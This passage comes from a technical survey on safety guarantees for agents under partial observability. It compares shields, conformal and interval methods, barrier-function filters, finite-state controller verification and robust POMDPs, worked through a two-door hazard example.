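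Scarbro and Mangal also searched within the intervals for error rates that caused as many failures as possible. With these error rates, the interval shield failed in 27% of TaxiNet runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%. The difference was much smaller in a separate set of TaxiNet runs, in which they also varied the width of the intervals. At β = 0.9 and each shield's best width, the interval shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%. On TaxiNet, the guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use intervals than the measured failure rates.

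Each decision on TaxiNet took 9 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with linear programs. The sound method was impractical on CartPole, which has 82 states, and Refuel, which has 344, but the sampled version took 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel. Every Refuel run with the sampled version got stuck with the threshold used in the table, but 18.5% finished safely with a lower one.

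Scarbro and Mangal measured how much the outer approximation exaggerates the danger by comparing each action's score with the lowest score among sampled beliefs. The average difference was 0.048 when the sampled error rates could change at every step. The exact score lies between the two, so the approximation itself lowers the score by at most about 0.05 on average. When the sampled rates stayed fixed for a whole run, the difference was 0.063. The additional 0.015 is an estimate of how much guarding against changing error rates lowers the score.

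### Letting the network report several states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) has the network report a set of states that should contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α, instead of modelling the error rates. The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

The sets come from conformal prediction, which determines their size from a separate collection of labelled images. For each image, the designer computes a score that is high when the network rates the true state as implausible. With 825 images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 785th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the score of its true state is equally likely to take any of the 826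 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 785 with probability 785/826, just over 0.95.

"Like the old ones" means the images are exchangeable, which is to say that their joint probability would be the same in any order. A controlled agent easily violates this assumption. Suppose 5% of the calibration images come from the edge of the taxiway, and the sets are always wrong there and always right elsewhere. Coverage is then 95%, as guaranteed. If the agent later spends half its time near the edge, coverage drops to 50%, even though the camera and the network are unchanged.

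Scarbro and colleagues recognise this problem. Their calibration images came from a simulated robot placed at random on a taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but leave to future work whether this would establish a guarantee. They hope to prove only that an allowed action probably leaves the agent able to stay safe if it sees perfectly from then on.

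They do prove a bound for agents that always see the state. It assumes that the agent never gets stuck and that the shield allows an action only if some policy can then keep the risk over a fixed number of steps to at most r. The agent's total risk over m steps is then at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. This bound weakens as m grows, in the same way as the one for interval POMDPs. For r = 0.1 and 30 steps, it is 0.96.

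In the simulations, a shield that used sets of possible states generally had fewer failures than one that used only the network's single best guess. Raising the coverage from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.995 made the sets larger, so there was more often no action that was acceptable in every state in the set.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared the two approaches on taxiing with the simulated network from the 2025 study. At a coverage of 0.995, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished safely in 2%. The interval shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and finished safely in 22%. At a coverage of 0.95, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The conformal shield ignores the history and the relative probabilities of the states in its set, so it tends either to allow too much or to block nearly everything. The comparison assumed exchangeability,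 which favours the conformal shield.

### When deployment differs from the data

Interval POMDPs are more robust to changes in the agent's own behaviour, because their intervals describe the sensor's error rates separately for each state. If the agent moves to the edge of the taxiway more often, it sees more images from there, but the error rate at each position stays the same.

This argument assumes that a state captures everything that affects the errors. Each of TaxiNet's five distance levels covers a range of positions. If the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between two levels, and a new controller keeps the aircraft there, the error rates for those levels rise.

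Changes in the surroundings can alter the error rates directly. Scarbro and Mangal call this "deployment shift" and present the intervals as a protection against it. The intervals give only limited protection, because the width of a Clopper–Pearson interval reflects only the number of images. A million images taken in sunshine would give very narrow intervals, which would almost certainly exclude the error rates in fog. A designer who expects fog has to include it in the test images or widen the intervals by judgement. If the intervals are widened by judgement, λ no longer follows from the data.

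Errors can also persist from one step to the next. Under the POMDP assumptions, earlier observations do not help predict the next one once the state is known. If an agent in front of the two doors photographs the same misleading reflection three times, it has only one piece of evidence, but the belief update treats the photographs as independent and raises the belief from 0.8 to 0.985. Letting the error rates vary within their intervals does not cover this case, because the network is wrong nearly every time while the reflection is present.

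### Safety filters for continuous beliefs

The methods described so far divide the world into a finite set of states. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) uses continuous positions and velocities, and represents the belief with thousands of particles. It adapts a tool from control theory called a control barrier function, which is a function h of the state that is negative in the unsafe region and nonnegative elsewhere. The controller limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero, so the system never enters the unsafe region.

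A robot that does not know its position cannot evaluate h, so the filter of Vahs and colleagues applies the condition to particles. Between two measurements, it repeats these steps:

1. For each of the N particles, record the lowest value of h since the last measurement.
2. Rank the particles by this value and keep the safest p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the permitted risk for the interval and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
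3. Find the control input closest to the one the robot wanted that meets the barrier condition for all p particles. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

The guarantee again comes from conformal prediction, applied to particles instead of images. If the true state is drawn at random from the same distribution as the particles, it is equally likely to have any rank, so it behaves like one of the p protected particles with probability at least 1 − ε.

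Earlier filters of this kind limited the risk only at each moment. This one limits it over the whole interval between measurements, because it ranks particles by their lowest value of h in that interval. Over a mission with M measurements, the probability of staying safe is at least (1 − ε)ᴹ. To keep the total risk below δ, the designer can set ε = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M). For δ = 0.05 and 50 measurements, ε is about 0.001, which requires at least 975 particles. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly has δ in place of 1 − δ, which would give ε = 0.058 and guarantee only a 5% chance of staying safe.

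This bound is also loose in practice. In one simulation, a robot could find its position only by bumping into walls. With ε = 0.1 and up to 50 measurements, the bound guarantees only that the robot stays safe for a full run with probability at least 0.005, but at the best settings it avoided the unsafe region in 97% of runs.

The filter works alongside a second controller that steers the robot towards places where it can reduce its uncertainty. In a simulation with an antenna that measures only distance, the robot reached the goal safely in 95 of 100 runs with both components, and in 40 without the filter. With the filter alone, it almost always stayed safe but reached the goal in only 5 runs, much like a shielded agent that gets stuck. Vahs and colleagues also ran the system on a floating robot, using 8,000 particles and making 50 safety decisions per second.

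The theorem requires that the quadratic program always has a solution and that a new measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw a measurement do this, but a surprising one could. The theorem also assumes that the particles are independent draws from the true belief, which is only approximately correct for a finite number of particles and requires the right sensor model. In the bumping simulation, the filter used the sensor's true error rate of 1%. If it had used a different rate, adding particles would not have corrected the belief.

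## Checking a policy after it has been trained

A shield restricts an agent while it learns. A designer can instead let the agent train freely in a simulator and then calculate how safe the finished policy is. The calculation is easy if the policy has a finite memory. Neural networks trained for hidden-state problems usually don't, so the designer must first replace the network with a simpler policy that behaves nearly the same way.

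### From a controller to a Markov chain

A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite set of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and the latest observation determine the next node and the action, or the probability of each action. In the two-door example, a controller that opens a door once one side leads by two needs three nodes, for leads of −1, 0 and 1.

To check a controller, consider pairs (s, n) of a hidden state and a memory node. The current pair determines the probability of every possible next pair, so the pairs form a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. Write P for its transition probabilities and x(s, n) for the probability that a run from (s, n) ever comes to harm. Then

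x(s, n) = Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · x(s′, n′),

where the sum is over all next pairs. The exceptions are that x = 1 if s is unsafe and x = 0 if no path from (s, n) leads to an unsafe state. This gives one linear equation per pair, and the equations have exactly one solution.

In the two-door example, suppose the hazard is on the left, and let xₙ be the probability of harm when "left" leads by n. The controller opens the safe door at a lead of 2 and the hazardous one at −2, so x₂ = 0 and x₋₂ = 1. The other three equations are

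x₁ = 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · x₀
x₀ = 0.8 · x₁ + 0.2 · x₋₁
x₋₁ = 0.8 · x₀ + 0.2 · 1

and their solution has x₀ = 1/17, the risk stated in the first section. By symmetry, the result is the same if the hazard is on the right.

If a controller waits for a lead of k and "left" is correct, a sequence of observations that ends with "left" ahead by k has k more correct observations than the same sequence with every "left" and "right" swapped, so it is 4ᵏ times as likely. Safe endings are therefore 4ᵏ times as likely as harmful ones, and the probability of harm is 1/(1 + 4ᵏ). This is 1/5 for k = 1, 1/17 for k = 2 and 1/65 for k = 3.

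Evaluating a fixed finite-state controller doesn't use beliefs, because the person checking it can track the hidden state and the controller's node together. *My Brain is Full* (2013) notes that this makes evaluation very easy in Hansen's 1998 planning algorithm, which represents every policy as a finite-state controller.

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, point out that checking a controller takes polynomial time, although finding a policy that meets a threshold is undecidable. They also prove that if some policy avoids harm with probability strictly above a threshold α, then some finite-state controller does too. Runs that stay safe forever eventually reach a belief from which the agent can avoid harm with probability one. So for some d, the policy reaches such a belief within d steps with probability above α. A controller can copy the policy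 for d steps and then switch to a finite-memory policy that avoids harm from there on.

A program could therefore check all deterministic controllers in order of size. It would eventually find one that meets the threshold if any exists, but would run forever if none does. This search is too slow in practice, so researchers use learning to propose good candidates.

### Extracting a controller from a neural network

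A recurrent neural network summarises the history in a memory vector of real numbers, which it updates after every observation. Because this vector can take infinitely many values, the induced Markov chain is infinite, and a model checker cannot solve it exactly.

*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) proposed extracting a finite-state controller from the network and checking the controller instead of the network. In this early version, the designer chose the controller's memory by hand, for example by having the controller move to a new node whenever an observation repeated. The network supplied only the action probabilities.

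Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, also took the memory from the network. They adapted a technique that Koul, Fern and Greydanus had introduced in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018):

1. Insert a small extra network that compresses the memory vector to B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3ᴮ possible values.
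2. Run the modified network in the POMDP many times. At each step, record the rounded memory, the action, the next observation and the next rounded memory.
3. Turn each rounded value that occurred into a memory node. The records show how the nodes follow one another, and the network's output gives the action probabilities.

A model checker then computes the controller's exact probability of harm in the model. According to the 2019 paper, the resulting guarantee does not carry over to the network, so a designer who wants it has to deploy the controller.

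### Retraining from counterexamples

If the controller fails the check, the solution of the linear equations shows which states have a high risk. Suppose the two-door controller with k = 2 must keep its risk below 0.05. Its risk is 0.059 from the start, but 0.247 at a lead of −1 with the hazard on the left. Carr and colleagues call high-risk states "critical" and use them as a counterexample, meaning evidence of how the policy violates the requirement.

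The 2019 method uses a linear program to improve the policy at these critical states. For each observation, the program adjusts the action probabilities to improve the outcome in the worst state with that observation. The method then generates new runs from the critical states and retrains the network on those runs.

In the 2020 method, the program first determines whether the controller needs more memory or the network needs more data. It measures the entropy of the action probabilities at the critical pairs, on a scale from 0, when one action is certain, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. High average entropy suggests that the network had too little training data for those pairs, so the program retrains it. If the entropy is low, the program gives the controller more memory.

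In one example, an agent cannot tell three states apart and has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. The controller's entropy is zero, so the program adds a second node. The controller can then meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

The retraining data come from a policy with access to the full state. This policy is easy to compute, but it never needs to gather information. In the two-door example, it would open the safe door at once, so a network that imitated it would never learn to listen. The 2019 experiments show a similar effect in a rock-sampling problem, where the training data contained no examples of testing a rock. On the largest version of this problem, the method scored 20.32, compared with 21.64 for an existing solver.

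The 2020 method handled larger problems than PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, the two solvers it was compared with. On a grid of 625 cells, it found a policy with an expected cost of 35.3, while both solvers ran out of memory. When the policy's memory was designed by hand, the cost on that grid was 531. The results do not fully support Carr and colleagues' claim that their policies are within 2% of the optimum. On a maze with 23 states, the extracted controller had a cost of 13.29, which is 10% higher than SolvePOMDP's 12.04.

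### What extraction loses

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it does not have to imitate a policy that sees everything. They use PPO, one of the standard algorithms mentioned earlier, and compare two ways to extract a controller from the network's recorded runs:

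- Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges the runs in a tree and merges points whose recorded futures are statistically indistinguishable. Each merged point becomes a memory node.
- Their own method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first. The second network's memory has a fixed number of nodes, so the user controls the size of the controller.

The table compares both with SAYNT, a planner that uses the model to search for controllers. Higher values are better. The first three rows show expected total rewards, and the last three show probabilities of completing the task.

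| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network, in simulation | Controller from Alergia | Controller from SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| Network | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

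SIG's controllers had only three memory nodes but performed almost as well as the network. They also did much better than SAYNT on the larger problems, with training and extraction taking about as long as SAYNT's 30-minute limit. However, even a small drop in performance can make a policy much less safe. On "Intercept", the network hardly ever failed in simulation, while the extracted controllers failed in 1% to 2% of runs. A requirement that at most 0.5% of runs fail would rule out both extracted controllers.

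Hudák and colleagues also look for a single controller that works across a family of POMDPs, with up to 12,000 members in their experiments. A verification program finds the member on which each extracted controller performs worst, and the network then trains on that member too. The final worst-case value therefore holds for every member. On the largest problem, the average worst-case reward was −87 with SIG and −2,114 with an earlier method that uses the model to improve a controller directly. The earlier method was slightly better on the two smallest problems.

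Extracting a controller from the network loses more performance in this setting, because the memory has to record evidence about which model is true. On one problem, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. An imitating network that kept its memory as real numbers matched the original network, so the loss came from the finite memory rather than from poor imitation.

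### Learning a controller by asking a planner

Chakraborty and colleagues obtain a controller without training a neural network. They adapt L*, an algorithm that reconstructs a finite-state machine by asking questions about its behaviour. Their questions go to DESPOT, an online planner that simulates possible futures and suggests an action. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the planner which action it would take after various histories.
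2. Build a controller that gives the same answers. It uses one memory node for all histories that lead to the same answers.
3. Compute the controller's probability of avoiding harm with a model checker. If it exceeds the threshold, return the controller.
4. Otherwise, search the unsafe runs for a history after which the controller and the planner choose different actions. Use it to refine the questions and return to step 2. If there is no such history, give up.

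In the paper's example, a robot must stay safe with probability above 0.7 on a grid where several cells look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays where it is. After the first questions, the controller always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and the probability that its first four moves all succeed is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, far above the 0.3 limit. The model checker returns this run as the counterexample. The next controller moves right three times and then up and down between two safe cells. It stays safe with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

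DESPOT discounts future harm by a factor of 0.95 per step, so harm after 100 steps has a weight of only 0.006 and barely affects the planner's choices. Bad choices by the planner may keep the method from finding a controller, but they cannot lead to a false guarantee, because the model checker computes the undiscounted probability. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the method succeeds if the planner's own policy meets the requirement with some margin and needs only finite memory. The finished controller also takes much less computation to run than the planner, because it only looks up its next action and node.

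### Improving a policy from logged data

Model checking requires a model. A designer who has no model and cannot experiment may still have records of an existing policy, such as the logs of a fixed maintenance schedule. Safe policy improvement uses these records to look for a better policy. "Safe" here means only that, with probability at least 1 − α over the data, the new policy's expected reward is no more than ζ below the old policy's. If the old policy is dangerous, the new one may be too.

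Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, extended the idea to policies with memory. They require the old policy to be a known finite-state controller. Each pair of a memory node and an observation then serves as a state of an ordinary MDP:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards of this MDP from the logs.
2. Mark an action in a pair as "unknown" if the logs contain it at most N times.
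3. Find the best policy in the estimated MDP that takes each unknown action with the same probability as the old policy.

The new policy therefore departs from the old one only where there is enough data. If the MDP has m pairs, A actions and Z observations, the permitted loss is

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2mA · 2ᶻ / α)) − G,

where V is the largest possible total reward, z in the exponent stands for Z, and G is the estimated improvement over the old policy.

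This bound is very loose. With ten pairs, three actions, two observations, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, the first term falls to a tenth of V only when N reaches about 11 million. Simão and colleagues used N between 5 and 100 in their experiments. Even at N = 100, the same calculation gives a permitted loss of 33V before subtracting G, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

The theorem also assumes that some fixed length of recent history is enough to predict everything that follows. No length is enough in the tiger problem, because old observations remain as informative as new ones. In the two-door example, a logged controller that stores the lead would avoid this difficulty, because the lead determines the belief exactly, but the designer would have to know in advance to store it.

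The method was nevertheless fairly reliable in practice. Simão and colleagues tested it on a maze, the tiger problem and a voicemail system that has to work out whether a user wants to keep a message. When data were scarce, learning without the constraint in step 3 often produced policies much worse than the original, and the constraint largely prevented this. The constraint did not help in the voicemail problem when the policy remembered only one observation. With enough data, the algorithm removed the old policy's random choices, which had partly made up for its lack of memory, and performance fell. Letting the policy remember two observations prevented this drop.

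### Proof compared with testing

A designer can also test a policy by running it many times and counting failures. Testing works for any policy, including a neural network, and needs no model if the runs take place in the real environment.

Suppose a policy causes harm with probability p per run and the designer observes no harm in n independent runs. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05:

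(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the risk is at most one in 10,000, the designer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the designer needs about 47,000 runs in total.

A proof can establish such low risks with much less work. In the two-door example, the controller with k = 7 has a risk of 1/16,385, which a computer can find by solving 26 equations. This meets the requirement of a risk below one in 10,000, but the controller would get through 30,000 test runs without harm only 16% of the time, so a test of that size would usually fail to certify it.

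Using tests to choose among policies weakens the bound further. If a designer tests 100 policies and picks one that had no failures, that policy may have passed by chance. Boole's inequality gives a bound of 7.6/n, instead of 3/n, that holds for all 100 policies at once with 95% confidence. This matters for methods that repeatedly revise and check a policy. With a model checker, the number of attempts makes no difference because each answer is exact for the model.

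Testing assumes that the runs are independent and that deployment resembles the test conditions. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) states the second assumption explicitly. It uses sampled runs to mark out a region of states from which a policy is probably safe. It draws both a strict and a lenient boundary for this region, then continues training the policy from states between the two. The method assumes that the agent sees the state and that all starting states are safe.

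### Verified bounds with learned dynamics

Some methods learn a model from data and then verify a policy against it, with an allowance for the model's errors. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, do this for policies that see a continuous state, such as the position and speed of a drone. To check a policy over K steps, they proceed as follows:

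1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Run the policy in the environment and measure how far the predictions are from the true states. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a margin for each step, so that a new run stays within all its margins with probability at least 1 − α.
3. For a new starting state, predict the whole run and surround each predicted state with its margin. The starting state passes if none of these sets touches the unsafe region.
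4. Repeat step 3 for N starting states and let v be the share that pass.

The theorem then gives the lower bound

Pr(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(log(2/δ) / (2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

The square root allows for the limited number of starting states, and δ is the probability that they are unrepresentative. Ma and colleagues use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.83, so the method cannot certify a risk below 17% with these settings.

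Plain testing could give a much stronger bound from the same data. If none of the 1,000 runs in step 2 is unsafe, the 3/n rule limits the risk to 0.003 with 95% confidence. Conformal reachability has the advantage of assessing each starting state separately. It also helps with training, because Ma and colleagues include an approximation of the margins in the training objective, which rewards the policy for behavior that is easy to verify.

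The theorem also assumes that the margins are reliable for every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. Subtracting α from the first factor instead of multiplying by 1 − α fixes this. The bound hardly changes if every starting state passes, but it falls from 0.40 to 0.35 if only half pass.

Ma and colleagues compared their method with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In a task where a cart balances a pole, none of the five had a useful verified bound beyond 20 steps, while the new method's policy had a high bound for at least 50. Two of the five did as well as the new method in drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still, which earned very little reward.

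## What each approach assumes about the environment

Winning regions, shields and model-checked controllers come with proofs about a model. To conclude that a real agent is safe, a designer also needs assumptions about the environment that no calculation on the model can establish. Constrained reinforcement learning can work without a model but depends on its own assumptions.

### From the model to the world

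For a shield that enforces almost-sure avoidance, the argument has five premises:

1. The model contains every transition that can occur.
2. The model contains every observation the agent can receive in each state.
3. Every dangerous state has the label "unsafe".
4. The estimated belief support always contains the true state.
5. The agent takes only actions that the shield allows.

If all five premises hold, the safety proof for shields also applies to the real agent, which never comes to harm. Each premise can fail in the keyhole version of the two-door example, where the shield lets the agent open the right-hand door once it has seen the hazard on the left.

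**A missing transition.** Suppose the wall between the two rooms has a third door, unknown to the designer, that the hazard can go through while the agent listens. The agent sees the hazard on the left and listens once more, and the hazard moves to the right. The agent's support is still {L}, so the shield lets it open the right-hand door. If the model had included the third door, listening again would have returned the support to {L, R}, and the shield would have blocked both doors until the next sighting. The guarantee is false even if the hazard moves only once in a million steps and the risk is tiny, so we can't tell from the failed assumption alone how much harm to expect.

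**A missing observation.** A reflection in the keyhole could show the hazard on the left when it is on the right. The model rules this out, so the estimator reduces the support to {L} and the shield allows the wrong door. If the agent looks again and sees the hazard on the right, the estimator removes L and the support becomes empty. A program that checks whether an action is safe in every state of the support would then allow every action. Finite-state controllers have a similar gap. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) defines a controller's memory update only for observations with positive probability in the model, so any other observation leaves the controller without a next node. A designer can treat such an observation as an alarm and stop the agent, but the first reflection would not trigger the alarm.

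The safety labels may be wrong. If the room on the right has a rotten floor but is labelled safe, the shield keeps the agent away from the labelled hazard but lets it fall through the floor. The calculation cannot detect this mistake, because the labels are its only definition of harm. The label on "stop" needs particular care, since designers often rely on stopping as the safe alternative, but a robot that stops in a doorway may block an escape route.

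**An unsound estimate.** To save memory, a programmer might drop states whose probability falls below 0.001. When the agent has observed "left" five more times than "right", the probability that the hazard is on the right is 1/1,025, so the estimator returns {L}. The shield then lets the agent open the right-hand door, a risk that the requirement forbids, even though the model is correct.

An agent might bypass its shield by sending commands to the motors through a route that the shield does not monitor. Brorholt and colleagues deliberately let their learning agent bypass the shield. At each step, with probability 0.05, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, because it might otherwise never discover that some blocked actions are safe. In the keyhole example, which has five actions, if an agent explored this way but otherwise looked until it saw the hazard and then opened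 the safe door, it would come to harm in about 9% of its training runs.

### Which wrong transitions are harmless

Carr and colleagues prove two theorems about how far the model's transitions may differ from the real ones. Let M be the real POMDP, with transition probabilities P, and let M′ be the designer's partial model, with transition probabilities P′. The two may differ only in their transition probabilities and rewards. They define two relations between the models:

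- M′ is graph-preserving if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇔ P′(s′ | s, a) > 0 for all states s and s′ and all actions a.
- M′ overapproximates the transition model of M if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ⇒ P′(s′ | s, a) > 0 for all s, s′ and a.

The theorems then state:

- **Reach-avoid.** If M′ is graph-preserving, a shield for a reach-avoid requirement in M′ is also a shield for that requirement in M.
- **Avoidance.** If M′ overapproximates the transition model of M, a shield for an avoidance requirement in M′ is also a shield for that requirement in M.

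A reach-avoid shield therefore needs a model with exactly the same possible transitions as reality, while an avoidance shield needs only a model that includes every real transition, even if it also includes others. The paper's sentence introducing the avoidance theorem reverses this condition by requiring every transition in the partial model to exist in reality. The designer who overlooked the third door included only real transitions, but the shield still failed.

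Extra transitions are harmless for avoidance because they can only add states to the support, and an action that is safe for the larger support is also safe for the smaller one.

Transitions that exist in the model but not in reality can keep an agent from reaching its goal. In the formulation of Carr and colleagues, observations depend only on the state, so "hazard on the left and visible" is a separate state, and a successful look is a transition to it. Suppose the agent faces two doors, with a hazard behind one, and somebody has covered the keyhole from inside. The model still contains the transition for a successful look, though it can no longer happen. The reach-avoid shield blocks both doors and also blocks stopping, so the agent stays safe but looks and listens forever without reaching the goal.

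When only avoidance matters, a designer can include every doubtful transition, but this makes the shield more restrictive. For example, if the hazard might move even while a door is opening, the shield never lets the agent open a door. The theorems also do not cover a hazard that can hide in a third room, because M and M′ must have the same states. They do not cover the keyhole's reflection either, because M and M′ must have the same observation probabilities.

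*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concedes that knowing the safety-relevant dynamics is a strong assumption but notes that most shielding methods make it.

### What constrained learning takes for granted

Constrained reinforcement learning aims for a weaker conclusion, that the deployed policy's average cost is close to the budget. It needs four premises:

1. The learner receives the correct cost whenever harm occurs.
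2. Training can continue after harm, because the damage is recoverable or somebody can reset the environment.
3. The learner has enough data to estimate the cost of its policy.
4. The deployed environment behaves like the training environment.

In the two-door example with one observation and a harm budget of 0.1, opening the more promising door causes harm with probability 0.2. If a detector misses half of all harms, the measured harm rate of always opening the more promising door is 0.1. The learner therefore accepts this policy as within the budget, although the true harm rate is twice the limit.

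Resets matter because the learner finds out about harm by causing it. The Lagrangian method ran at twice the harm budget for its first 40 updates, so with 100 runs per update the agent comes to harm about 800 times. This is acceptable in a simulator but not in a building with one robot. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, object that some earlier theory assumed a perfect simulator that the learner can query from any state, which is an even stronger assumption than resets.

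A learner can miss a large risk if it takes too few samples. It has about an 11% chance of seeing no harm in ten test runs of the policy that always opens a door. If the requirement is that harm never occurs, the learnability theorem of Yang, Littman and Carbin shows that no number of samples is enough in every environment.

An estimate that is correct in training can be wrong in deployment if the environment changes. If the deployed sensor is correct with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, waiting for a lead of two carries a risk of 0.155 instead of 0.059. This change would not affect the support-based shield, because the same observations remain possible. The third door would cause errors in the shield but not necessarily in the learner. If the training environment also has such a door, the learner's cost includes the harm from it, even though nobody has modelled the door.

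### Who can observe the cost

In a constrained POMDP, the cost c(s, a) depends on a state the agent cannot see, so the source of the cost signal is not obvious.

Sometimes the agent can observe the cost it incurs, and it should then use that cost to update its belief. Suppose touching a door gives the agent a mild shock, which counts as a small cost, if the hazard is behind it. One touch shows which door is safe. An agent that adds up its costs but leaves them out of its belief ignores its best evidence about where the hazard is.

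In other cases only the trainer knows the cost. In the grid experiment of Zaccaria and colleagues, the environment assigned a cost when the agent entered unsafe cells, which the agent could not reliably identify. A simulator can always do this because it stores the true state. But after deployment there may be nobody to measure the cost, so neither the agent nor its operator would notice if the cost exceeded the budget.

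If nobody can observe the cost, the agent can estimate it from its belief as Σₛ b(s) c(s, a). Computing the belief requires a model of the transitions and the sensor, which model-free learning is meant to avoid. An error in this model can also hide the harm that the error causes. For example, an agent that assumes its sensor's accuracy is 0.8 would record an average cost of at most 0.059 for opening a door at a lead of two, even if the true accuracy were 0.7 and the true cost 0.155.

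A shield's designer must label every state in advance, including states the agent may never visit, but nobody has to detect harm during a run. A learner needs labels only for the states it visits, but it needs each label when it reaches the state. Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, assign a cost of 1 whenever the next state has the label "unsafe", so their learner must read that label at every step.

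### When only the probabilities are uncertain

A robust POMDP, also called an uncertain POMDP, assumes a partly known model, with a set of possible values for each transition probability. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) states the design problem as finding one finite-state controller that meets the specification for every choice of probabilities from these sets. Uncertainty about observations fits the same framework, because a designer can rewrite it as uncertainty about transitions.

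To check a controller, the designer again forms pairs of a hidden state s and a memory node n, but solves for the worst case. If x(s, n) is the highest probability of harm from a pair, then

x(s, n) = max_P Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · x(s′, n′),

where the maximum is over all permitted probabilities and x = 1 in unsafe states. Suppose the accuracy of the sensor in front of the two doors is between 0.7 and 0.8. The worst case is 0.7 at every step, so the controller that waits for a lead of two has a guaranteed risk of at most 9/58, or 0.155. To guarantee a risk below 0.1, the agent has to wait for a lead of three, which lowers the bound to 0.073.

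This calculation assumes dynamic uncertainty, in which the probabilities may change at each step within their limits. Under static uncertainty, they are unknown but fixed. Suppose an agent comes to harm only if a latch sticks on the first attempt and releases on the second, and the latch sticks with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If this probability is fixed, the risk is at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it can change between attempts, the risk can reach 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The dynamic bound is always valid for the static case, but it may be far too cautious.

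Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, search for a good controller by alternating between two steps:

1. Choose one POMDP from the set, train a recurrent neural network on it and extract a finite-state controller.
2. Compute the controller's worst-case cost over the whole set, then use a linear program to find a POMDP that is especially bad for this controller. Return to step 1 with that POMDP.

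In one test, an aircraft has to avoid another. The probability that the pilot responds and the probability that the other aircraft changes direction are each between 0.6 and 0.8. The median worst-case cost over 20 training runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the best result from the earlier method in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020). No controller can get below 94.2. The earlier method did better on "Intercept" when it used three memory nodes. On "Evade", networks trained without regard to the uncertainty sometimes did better than those trained for the worst case. The bound is valid regardless of how well the network was trained, because the second step computes it from the controller.

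Galesloot and colleagues use only probability intervals that exclude zero, so the designer still has to know which transitions are possible. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) allows sets that include zero. A designer could then specify a probability between 0 and 0.1 that the hazard moves through the third door, and use the same range for the probability that a look through the keyhole succeeds. The agent must avoid harm in case the third door exists, but it cannot rely on the keyhole, because looking through it might never succeed. This deals with the problem of extra transitions in reach-avoid shields, as long as the designer knows which transitions are in doubt.

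Latha and colleagues prove that robust POMDPs are equivalent to games in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities after each action. They assume the opponent can choose independently for each state and action, from a set with finitely many corners. Almost-sure avoidance therefore remains EXPTIME-complete, as with known probabilities, and threshold requirements remain undecidable. Almost-sure reaching is also EXPTIME-complete if the opponent sees the full state. If the opponent sees only part of it, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable.

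### Shields built on learned dynamics

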